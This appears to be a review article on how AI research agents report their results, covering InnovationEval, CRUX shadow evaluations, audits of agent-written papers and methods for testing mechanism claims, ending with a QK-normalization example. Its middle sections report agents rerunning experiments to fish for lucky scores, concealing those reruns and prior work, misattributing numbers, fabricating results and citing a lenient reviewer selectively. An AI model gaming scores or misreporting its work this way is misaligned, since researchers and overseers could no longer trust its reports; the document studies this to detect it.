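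They also found that several accepted settings were no longer the best choice when the task changed. Turning off Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10. Turning a mild version back on gained 0.77 points on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories and was tested with a larger network. The agent carried its old settings over to the new task and reexamined them only after the researchers told it to.

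## InnovationEval and the CRUX evaluations: agents' research claims checked by people

In the August speedrun, a program that the agents could not edit judged each result only by its score, so an agent could give any reason for an improvement. In two other evaluations from 2026, people also checked the reasons by reading the agents' reports and transcripts. Agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval inflated their results and described in detail mechanisms that did little. In the CRUX evaluations, led by Princeton University researchers, agents dropped their most attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

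### Matching a method the models had not seen

InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one people recently published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each agent had to beat a strong existing baseline with a new method for training a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI then compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from January 2026 that neither model had seen.

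After a failed attempt, SDPO shows the model feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution from the same batch, and recomputes the probability the model gives to each token of its original answer. Training then moves the model's predictions without the feedback toward its predictions with it. Each token therefore gets its own correction, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

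*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO and tuned the hyperparameters of both. On a set of programming problems, SDPO solved 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

The second lead is an average over ten combinations of model and task, and it varies widely among them. SDPO finished behind GRPO on three. About 70% of the total lead comes from one combination, an OLMo model on chemistry, where SDPO reached 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Without it, SDPO would lead by about one point on average. How hard it is to match SDPO therefore depends a great deal on the model and task.

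### From 35% of the gain to 15%

Only one of the two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved on the baseline. Its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, and 15% after Owen and Bye made two corrections.

One correction Owen and Bye made was to compare scores after similar amounts of elapsed time, because Sol's method made training significantly slower. This seems fair, since Hübotter and colleagues had also compared SDPO and GRPO after equal hours of training on science and tool use. SDPO adds little time because it only rescores answers the model has already generated.

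The other correction excluded gains that did not come from the method. Sol had repeated some training runs almost unchanged, and luck in those repeats had raised its score. SDPO led by 7.6 points on the programming problems. For a lead of that size, 35% would be 2.7 points and 15% would be 1.1.

Owen and Bye think Sol got the remaining 15% by copying earlier methods it had access to, so even that part was probably not an invention.

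Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. The agent had reported an improvement, but Owen and Bye attribute it to random noise.

### Reruns and what the agents disclosed

Both agents inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. Each repeat gave a useless method another chance at a lucky score, the same selection effect as in the speedrun.

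Repeating a run is good practice if the researcher reports the average, but the agents used their reruns to search for a better score. The same reruns could have shown how much scores vary by chance, and so how large a gain would need to be before anyone should believe it.

In their transcripts, both agents correctly noted that reruns would falsely raise their scores, but they went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the weights saved during a run). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the metrics. Sol did not mention its reruns at all.

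Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. They leave open whether it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. The answer matters little to someone using the results, because Sol's write-up left out the reruns and its readers could not correct for them either way.

### Detailed accounts of mechanisms that did little

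The agents were also unreliable about why their methods supposedly worked. Both described their mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. The agents left out that their methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, though Owen and Bye do not accuse them of writing outright falsehoods.

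This goes further than the mistakes about PPO and batch normalization, because Fable 5 had no improvement to explain. In those cases, people had given a doubtful reason for a real effect.

A detailed description can hide this problem. Readers can use it to follow each step of the mechanism and check that the code matches, but they can't tell from it whether the score would fall without the mechanism. An ablation over a few seeds would test that directly. Detail is also weaker evidence of careful work when a language model wrote it, because the model can write fluent technical explanations in seconds, whether or not the experiments support them.

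### Models that knew about SDPO

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorized the paper's details, so their results tested whether an agent can get a known method to work and were not a fair test of invention.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of any agent, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO or say that it had started from existing work, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments gave negative results. It then presented a different change, which contributed little to its score, as its main novelty.

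All four agents therefore misled readers about where their scores came from. Astra's case would be the hardest to catch by experiment. If SDPO's ideas produced most of Astra's gain, as Owen and Bye believe, an ablation would correctly show that those parts of the recipe mattered, but not that someone else had invented them. Epoch AI's staff could tell because they knew the SDPO paper and could see what the agent had searched for.

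In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and the agent still fell short of the paper's result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. Fable 5.1's failed attempt and Kimi K3's trouble with SOAP in the speedrun support this. But published gains often shrink when other people rebuild a method, so a human team reproducing SDPO with the same code and computing time might also see some of the shortfall.

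### Two unpublished research questions

InnovationEval gave the agents a score to raise, but many research questions have no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used what they call shadow evaluations. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't have memorized the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

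Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asked whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. It sought a detector that warns when such a model has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

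An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own use of the model, separate GPU credits and full web access. The agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the evaluators rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper 1.

### Attractive claims that the agents dropped

These agents were much more willing than the ones in InnovationEval to report unfavorable results. The Personas agent had planned to claim that training a model to show a trait also changes behavior it was not trained on. It found no such effect in an early test and dropped the claim. Later, it compared its method with a rival that steers the network's internal signals without changing its weights. It gave both methods the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. The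 agent still reported this result, which came from the kind of equal comparison that many of the optimizer papers had skipped.

The TabPFN agent passed a similar test. It had concluded that a detector gains nothing from looking inside the model. When it repeated the work on a second model, the result briefly seemed to show a gain. The agent checked the statistics, found an error and kept its negative conclusion.

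Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. In a survey beforehand, seven of the 11 project members who answered the question had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or keep reanalyzing the data until something looked significant.

Kirgis and colleagues found five instances in which a subagent, a second copy of the model working on part of the task, invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check such work and caught all five before the final draft.

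### Negative claims that went too far

An agent can report a negative result accurately and still draw too broad a conclusion from it. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, but their failure does not show that untried signals would fail too. A small experiment that finds no effect may also have been too small to detect one.

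The TabPFN paper also made one positive claim, that the agent's own detector, which used only the model's predictions, beat two earlier ones. But the agent wrote its own version of one of these, D3M, even though the original code was public, so the baseline may have been weaker than the real method. The agent's detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen also thought the detector was essentially an existing method.

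The Personas paper's weak point was measurement. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this potentially circular. A model that had only picked up the vocabulary would score well, so the measure could not show whether the agent had changed anything deeper.

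AI reviewers warned the agents about many of these faults. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but no more informative. In their final reports, both agents selectively cited the verdict of an outside review tool that was much more lenient than the others and had recommended accepting early drafts.

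### One model, two kinds of conduct

Different models alone may not explain the difference between the studies. The main CRUX runs used Opus 4.8, which InnovationEval did not, but Kirgis and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that concealed its reruns in InnovationEval. They gave Sol the TabPFN question, using OpenAI's Codex software, and it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

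The tasks probably explain some of this. The InnovationEval agents had to beat a noisy score, which a lucky rerun could raise. The CRUX agents had no single score to inflate, and they were writing for reviewers who were instructed on the review form to reward candor about limitations. Giving up an exciting claim may also have been easier, because the agents had to submit a paper and a negative result was a quick way to finish one. Some of Kirgis's collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking.

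This explanation is only a guess because there were so few runs. InnovationEval had one target method, and CRUX had two questions and five runs, including two pilots. Both studies can show that an agent is capable of a behavior, but not how often it occurs.

Their findings about research ability need similar caution. SDPO is a human idea that succeeded, and most do not, so matching it in a single attempt is a demanding test. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 on their questions because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in InnovationEval, Fable 5's failure there may understate what the underlying model can do. However, Fable 5 did produce the best result in the August speedrun.

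The CRUX reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. They released the reviews and logs so that others can check their judgment, but withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the question that was still unpublished. Larger samples will be hard to get this way because each review takes days of work from someone who already knows the question well.

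## Audits of agent-written papers: numbers from the wrong run and reasons the data contradict

In InnovationEval and the CRUX evaluations, people closely checked a few agents' reports. Larger audits have compared hundreds of agent-written papers with the code, logs and result files behind them, mostly using an AI model as the judge. Most of the papers contained numbers or descriptions that did not match what the agents had done. A smaller study of a physics problem also checked the agents' explanations and found several that conflicted with the agents' own data.

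### Early audits

In 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart examined the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs experiments and writes whole papers. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), they found invented numbers, as well as conclusions the experiments did not support. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) adds that 42% of the system's experiments failed.

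*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 research tasks collected from machine learning workshops. According to Alfaqeeh, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases Chen and colleagues inspected.

Both audits tested systems from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current agents. The 80% figure also combines fabricated results, which no experiment produced, with invalid results, which can come from a real experiment that was badly designed or run.

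### Papers that do not match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on unsolved problems. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and scientific machine learning. They also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted every problem, with no time limit, and submitted a paper, code and logs for each. GPT-6 Astra then judged each of the 135 submissions four times.

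Only 21 submissions met all the integrity criteria: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents had none. No submission met the scientists' full standard.

A paper failed if it missed even one criterion. Lowering the pass mark to 90% of the criteria would let 31 submissions pass, but they would still all come from the same three agents.

Of the 114 submissions that failed, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as if the program had computed them.

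An agent can report unfinished work as complete through carelessness alone. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

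### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalyzed all 540 judgments from the benchmark and found the same pattern in more detail. Papers failed criteria that compare the paper with the code 52% of the time, criteria that trace numbers to their source 38% of the time, and criteria aimed at hard-coded values only 1% of the time. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

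Annotators labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out where the unsupported numbers came from. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, the annotators traced 158 to the result the paper described. They found 47 in the agent's files only as something other than that result, and could not find the remaining six.

The 47 are misattributed numbers, meaning real results reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. They make up 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81% after correcting for how the researchers chose the sample. Here are some examples:

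| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline run |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different ablation |
| An average error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
| A computing overhead of 1.57 times | A log entry saying that one step took 1.57 seconds |

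Reporting a number from the wrong run is especially harmful when evaluating a design change, because it credits the new method with the baseline's score. A reader who reruns the baseline would get 0.9992 and might conclude that the paper was accurate.

Searching the files for a reported number does not catch these mistakes, because the number does appear in them. In the labeled samples, such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to create decoys known to be wrong. About 87% of the decoys still matched a value in the files, which can contain thousands.

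The decoys also weaken the case that the 47 numbers were real results in the wrong place. If an agent had made up all 53 unsupported numbers, about 87% would probably have matched something by chance, close to the 89% that did. The individual matches are better evidence that the results were real. An invented fidelity could easily match a timing entry, but it would match another run's fidelity less often, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues report only a few matches with unrelated entries.

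### Tracing a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that checks whether a number in a paper belongs to the result the paper describes. It does not use a language model, so anyone can rerun it and get the same answer.

The program collects each number that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the words around it or the headings of its table. It then looks for matching values in the result files, after rounding, and scores how well the words attached to each value fit the paper's words:

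score = words in common / √(words in either × words around the number in the paper)

In an invented example, a number in the paper has eight distinct words around it, a file entry has five, and they have three in common. There are ten distinct words in total, so the score is 3 / √80, or about 0.34, which is above the program's minimum of 0.12.

A reported number also has to match the files better than ten decoys, made by moving its last digit up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If a decoy matches just as well, the reported number's match could be a coincidence.

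One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number because the match scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not certify the result.

The program certified 85 of the labeled numbers, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92%. But it certified only 23% of all the numbers. In a sample set aside for the final test, an estimated 57% of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not a sign of error. A certificate also does not show that the experiment was sound.

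Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, had the opposite weakness when given the same evidence. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work better together. Among numbers the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

The researchers then ran the program on 99 of the 135 submissions. The table compares its results with the judge's:

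| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity, of 15 | Integrity criteria met | Numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 17.3% |
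| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 16.7% |

The scores in the last column must depend partly on how easily the program can check each agent's papers, as well as on how traceable the agent's numbers are. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the scores to traceability because the program seemed to recognize traceable numbers equally well for different agents. But the program certifies only about a third of traceable numbers overall, so an agent whose numbers were all traceable should score about a third if its papers were as easy to check as everyone else's. GPT-6 Astra and Sol score far higher, so their papers must be easier to check, perhaps because their result files have clearer labels. Astra's score also comes from only four papers.

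Opus 5.5 did well with the judge but poorly with the program, possibly because the judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper and mostly checked the main results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis that needs more labeled numbers from that agent.

### A second judge

GPT-6 Astra had judged all the papers, including its own. To see how much the results depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Opus passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six.

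The judges disagreed on eight submissions, and Opus was more lenient on seven. If both judges were equally likely to be the more lenient one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the doubled pass rate alone is weak evidence that Opus is more lenient. The individual criteria give stronger evidence, because Opus's failure rate on them was 5.4 percentage points lower per submission, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

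Opus was most lenient toward models from Anthropic, its own developer, but the sample was too small to show favoritism. The two judges also ran in different software. Both ranked OpenAI's agents as a group first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, so the order of the groups is more reliable than the figure of 21 passes in 135. Experts did not settle the disputed criteria, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

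### Right results with wrong reasons

A paper can report every number correctly and still explain the result wrongly. Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, looked for such cases in 28 runs of a coding agent on a simulation of a particle detector buried in ice. The agent had to find out whether the arrival times of light at the detector can distinguish electrons from muons, their heavier relatives.

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so some of its photons reach the detector almost simultaneously and a few arrive later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first is therefore a good way to distinguish the two. The standard deviation of the arrival times is less reliable, because it barely differs between muons and electrons at 10 meters and is larger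 for muons at 20 and 25.

Eulig counted a run as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if it met two conditions:

- The result held up when he reran the agent's method on the agent's own data, at the distances the agent had given as evidence.
- The agent's explanation either contradicted its own data or claimed to hold more generally than its tests supported.

A run whose final method came with no explanation could not count. Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 of the runs, five with each of four prompts:

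| Prompt | Correct answer, wrong mechanism |
|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 |
| Five-step procedure that includes challenging the conclusions | 0 of 5 |
| The good measure, with its formula and physics | 0 of 5 |
| Background notes that include a false claim | 1 of 5 |

Two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were each run once with every prompt. Three of these eight runs had the fault, including both runs with the five-step procedure. The procedure may help one model and not another, though one run per model is very little evidence.

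The agents in the three faulty runs with the open question made the same mistake. Each measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of an event's total duration. At 10 meters this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents attributed the difference to a sharper leading edge in electron light. The difference actually arose because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones lengthened the total duration and most of the others fell within its first quarter. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the order reversed, to 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons.

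### One run in detail

The nineteenth run shows that an agent can be careless with its own claims even when it carefully checks someone else's. The background notes included the false claim that electrons have a larger share of early photons. The agent measured the share, found the opposite and rejected the claim, as did the other four agents that received those notes.

The agent then chose the standard deviation of the arrival times as its best measure. It said that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the arrival times by 10 to 15 nanoseconds at all distances. Under that explanation, muons and electrons should differ most clearly at 10 meters, but the agent's own table gave standard deviations at that distance of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

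The agent also dismissed the share of early photons, claiming that the direction of the difference was not consistent. In its own table, muons had the larger share at every distance: 0.365 against 0.170 at 10 meters, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20, and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25. The agent's doubt was more reasonable at 25 meters than Eulig's account of this run suggests. Only about four photons per event reach the detector at that distance, and muons had the smaller share in 11 of the 26 runs that measured it there, though never at 10 or 20 meters.

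The standard deviation distinguished the particles at 20 and 25 meters, so a reviewer who looked only at those results would have approved the paper. But someone who relied on the explanation and used the method at 10 meters would have found that it hardly worked.

### The regime-shift check

Eulig proposes that a reviewer use the agent's explanation to predict which group should score higher under a nearby condition that the agent did not cite as evidence, then compare the prediction with data from that condition. If the prediction fails, a person should review the explanation before anyone accepts it. The check requires at most one more simulation, and in these runs the agents already had the data they needed.

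Kunstner and colleagues used similar reasoning in their full-batch test of the noise explanation for Adam's lead over SGD.

The check flagged four of the seven faulty runs. The other three were the runs with the open question, and Eulig needed a second check to catch them, which recalculated the result with the measure he already knew to be good. Researchers working on a new problem would not have such a measure. Eulig also designed both checks after he had classified the runs, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new runs.

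A correct explanation can fail the check if the data are noisy. In one of the four flagged runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that muon light is more spread out because muon tracks are long. Its own run at 25 meters showed the reverse, so the check flagged it. But when Eulig combined all the runs at that distance, muon light was more spread out. One extra run per condition is therefore too few when results vary this much. A wrong explanation can also pass if it happens to predict the right direction.

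Eulig claims only that the fault exists. The study covers one physics problem, and Eulig alone classified the runs. Even if the 20 Claude runs were typical of such work, four faulty runs would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

### Missing baselines and ablations

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks in seven scientific fields and ran each of eight agents once on every task. An AI judge read the code, logs and reports from all 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure.

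In 374 runs (46.8%), the judge found that the agent had left out a strong baseline or had not done proper ablations. It found a partial case in another 163 runs. Fei and colleagues do not count the two problems separately, so the number of runs that lacked proper ablations is unknown.

The rate may also be too high. The judge's instructions asked for 25 to 40 distinct problems in most runs, and a program sent back reports that listed too few. A judge that has to find so many problems will probably count some doubtful ones. The judge's labels agreed well with human experts' labels on 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues do not report the agreement for each kind of failure, and they place this kind in a group they consider less reliable.

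One of their examples shows how a missing baseline can produce a large false gain. An agent reported average errors of 5.95% for a simple forecasting model based on decision trees and 48.79% for an LSTM, and concluded that deep sequence models are unnecessary. But it had given only the tree model earlier values of the quantity being predicted, including the value one hour before, which its own analysis found to be the most useful input. To test the conclusion, the agent would have had to give both models the same inputs.

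Inaccurate descriptions were more common than invented results, as they were in the reanalysis by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The judge found that the code differed from the stated method in 72.1% of runs and that results were fabricated in 15.6%. In 43.8%, it found that an agent had reached a good result through a bug, leaked data or luck. This last category is broader than Eulig's because it covers faulty experiments as well as faulty explanations.

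The most frequent failure, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the paper without fixing it. In another forecasting task, an agent reported that a simple model had 22.4% less error than an LSTM. The LSTM had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its own review that the main claim relied on a baseline that was "almost certainly broken". The agent could have retrained the LSTM or compared the simple model with a forecast that repeats the last known value, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

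## How to test the stated reason for a change

Testing the reason a paper gives for its numbers requires separate experiments, because checking the numbers against the paper's files doesn't test that reason. The researchers in the earlier cases used several such experiments, which together make up a general method.

### Two links in a chain

A mechanism claim has two links. The change alters some measurable quantity, M, and M alters the outcome:

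change → M → outcome

For the engineer's smoothing layer, M is the smoothness of the signals and the outcome is the loss. An ablation removes everything the layer does, including any smoothing and whatever the extra weights contribute, so the loss rises no matter which of these was responsible. The ablation therefore supports the attribution claim, but it doesn't test whether the layer smooths the signals or whether smoother signals lower the loss.

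Five kinds of experiment do test the chain, and the cheapest comes first:

1. Measure whether the change moves M. If it doesn't, the reason is wrong and the other tests are unnecessary. Santurkar and colleagues found in this way that batch normalization made layer inputs only slightly steadier.
2. Keep the change but block its effect on M. The gain should disappear. The same group added noise after each batch normalization layer, and most of the gain remained.
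3. Leave out the change and produce M by other means. The gain should appear anyway. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen's score without any training by prompting it to use Python, the habit that random rewards had strengthened.
4. Run a control that has the form of the change but lacks the supposed cause. It should not help. Random rewards are a control of this kind for any reward that is meant to teach mathematics.
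5. Predict a setting where the gain should vanish or grow, and try it. Kunstner and colleagues did so with full batches, where the noise explanation predicted no gap between Adam and SGD. Eulig's regime-shift check applies the same idea to an agent's explanation.

A change can improve the property it was meant to improve, and that property can lower the loss, yet the property may explain little of the gain. Suppose a smoothing layer lowers the loss by 0.10 and raises smoothness by two units (these numbers are invented). If raising smoothness by one unit in some other way lowers the loss by 0.01, the added smoothness accounts for only about 0.02 of the gain.

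### An example: normalizing queries and keys

In a Transformer's attention layers, each token has a query and a key, which are lists of d numbers. The layer compares the query q of one token with the key k of another by computing an attention logit:

logit = (q · k) / √d

The softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much the first token draws on each of the others. If one logit is far above the rest, it gets nearly all the weight. Query-key normalization divides every query and key by its root-mean-square size before the logits are computed. Each then has length √d, so no logit can exceed √d, which is 8 when d is 64. Many versions also multiply by a learned scale, which loosens this limit.

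The usual reason given for normalizing is that attention logits otherwise grow until training diverges, especially at high learning rates. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) could train a model with 1.2 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.3 when they used normalization. Without it, models diverged at high learning rates, and larger models diverged at lower rates than small ones. Here M is the largest attention logit, which they recorded in the first layer after 2,000 steps, and the outcome is whether training diverges.

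A rival explanation comes from Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, who suggest that the important quantity is how much the logits change from one step to the next. If Q and K contain all the queries and keys, and ΔQ and ΔK are their changes in one step, then:

change in logits ≈ (Q × ΔKᵀ + ΔQ × Kᵀ) / √d

Large queries amplify any change in the keys, and large keys amplify any change in the queries. Normalization limits these changes as well as the size of the logits, so the two explanations often make the same prediction:

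| Run | If the size of logits matters | If their change per step matters |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize and record the logits | Logits stay small | Logits change slowly |
| Normalize, then multiply the logits by 1,000 | Training suffers | Training suffers |
| Cap the logits without normalizing | Higher learning rates work | Higher learning rates work |
| Normalize in a way that lets some logits grow | Little gain | Little gain |
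| Use a low learning rate | No gain | No gain |
| Large logits that change slowly | Training diverges | Training is stable |
| Small logits that change quickly | Training is stable | Training diverges |

The first five runs follow the list of tests in order. The final two runs are the only ones that separate the explanations.

### What the published runs found

Normalization usually limits the logits. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that the logits of a model with 400 million weights rose slowly and then leveled off, which it says is expected from the learned scales. But a method's name does not guarantee its effect on M. The models in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) used normalization and the Muon optimizer, and their logits kept growing. The developers normalized across a whole attention layer, which fixes the combined size of its heads (the parts that compute attention in parallel)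 but lets individual heads grow. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth. The developers kept the layer-wise version in their main experiments for comparison, so the growth apparently did not ruin those runs.

Wortsman and colleagues also kept normalization but blocked its effect on M. In a network with 10 million weights, they scaled up the normalized queries and keys until the largest logit was near a chosen value. The loss worsened when this value was around 1,000. At 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model with no attention or feedforward layers.

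For the third test, Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of improving LLM training stability*, used a smooth cap instead of normalization, keeping every logit between −50 and 50. Their unmodified 830-million-weight model trained at a learning rate of 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. With either the cap or normalization, it trained at 0.04 and diverged at 0.06. Each result comes from one seed, but a nearly sevenfold increase in the highest learning rate that worked is probably not luck.

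The most impressive evidence is a successful prediction. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that every run with a logit above 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the logits of smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion weights, trained without normalization at a learning rate of 0.01, would also exceed 10,000. When they trained it, the model diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

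All of this supports the view that limiting the logits stabilizes training, but it does not favor large logits over large changes in the logits as the cause of instability. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 also multiplies their change per step by 1,000, and a cap limits both size and change.

Anson and Aitchison have the best evidence for the rival explanation. They trained models with a billion weights at a learning rate of 0.03, and training became stable when they lowered the rate only for the query and key weights. Training did not become stable with QK clip, a method that shrinks those weights whenever a logit passes a threshold of 30 or 100. Because QK clip limits size directly, its failure counts against the size explanation. However, QK clip acts only after a step, and at such a high learning rate the logits may already have gone far past the threshold. Anson and Aitchison's own method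 also kept the largest logit small in the runs where they recorded it, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right either.

The last two runs in the table would separate the size of the logits from how quickly they change. An engineer could get large logits that change slowly by normalizing, multiplying the logits by a constant, and lowering the learning rate of the query and key weights to compensate. Normalizing without a learned scale and raising that learning rate could instead give small logits that change quickly. As an invented example, logits in the first run might reach 1,000 and change by 0.02 per step, while those in the second might reach 8 and change by 1 per step.

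If only the first run diverges, size is the better explanation, and if only the second diverges, change is the better one. If both diverge, either quantity can cause divergence. If neither does, the result counts against both explanations, at least at these values. The engineer should check for divergence and not just a high loss, because attention that starts with huge logits and changes slowly may barely learn, which would keep the loss high without divergence.

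### Where the tests can mislead

A poor proxy for the property an explanation relies on can make a good explanation look bad, or a bad one look good. Many researchers track attention entropy, which is low when each token puts nearly all its weight on one token. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found that low entropy and unstable training tend to occur together. But in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) found entropy near zero in a model that trained normally, where each token attended almost entirely to itself. Crashed models also had low entropy, but the attention patterns of their different tokens had become nearly alike, a difference that measuring entropy alone would miss.

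The effect of an intervention can also depend on when in training it is made, so testing it at only one point can lead to the wrong general conclusion. Zhai and colleagues suddenly multiplied the logits of an image network by ten. When they did this at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the learning rate was still rising, training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the network recovered, though with lower accuracy.

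Most interventions also change more than M. Normalization removes the differences in length between keys, and Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, argue that these differences carry information about which tokens should receive attention. When they shuffled the lengths among keys from different texts, the loss of an ordinary model with 190 million weights rose by 0.188, while that of a normalized model hardly changed. Normalization could therefore stabilize training and still discard useful information, and the final loss would reflect both effects.

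Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, changed one part of normalization without changing its limit on the logits. Their variant divides queries by their size as usual but treats that size as a constant when computing gradients. For any given weights, the network's outputs are exactly the same. Over six seeds, the variant raised a small language model's test loss by 0.060, so the limit on the logits is not all that matters. With a learned scale, the difference fell to 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero.

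They then tested an obvious reason for the harm. The variant made the query weights grow to about four times their usual size, and such large weights turn more slowly. Zhang and colleagues split the difference between the two gradients into a part that only changes the size of the query weights and everything else, and trained with each separately:

| Part of the gradient difference kept | Size of query weights, relative to standard training | Rise in test loss |
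|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.22 | 0.058 |
| Only the part that changes their size | 3.52 | 0.003 |
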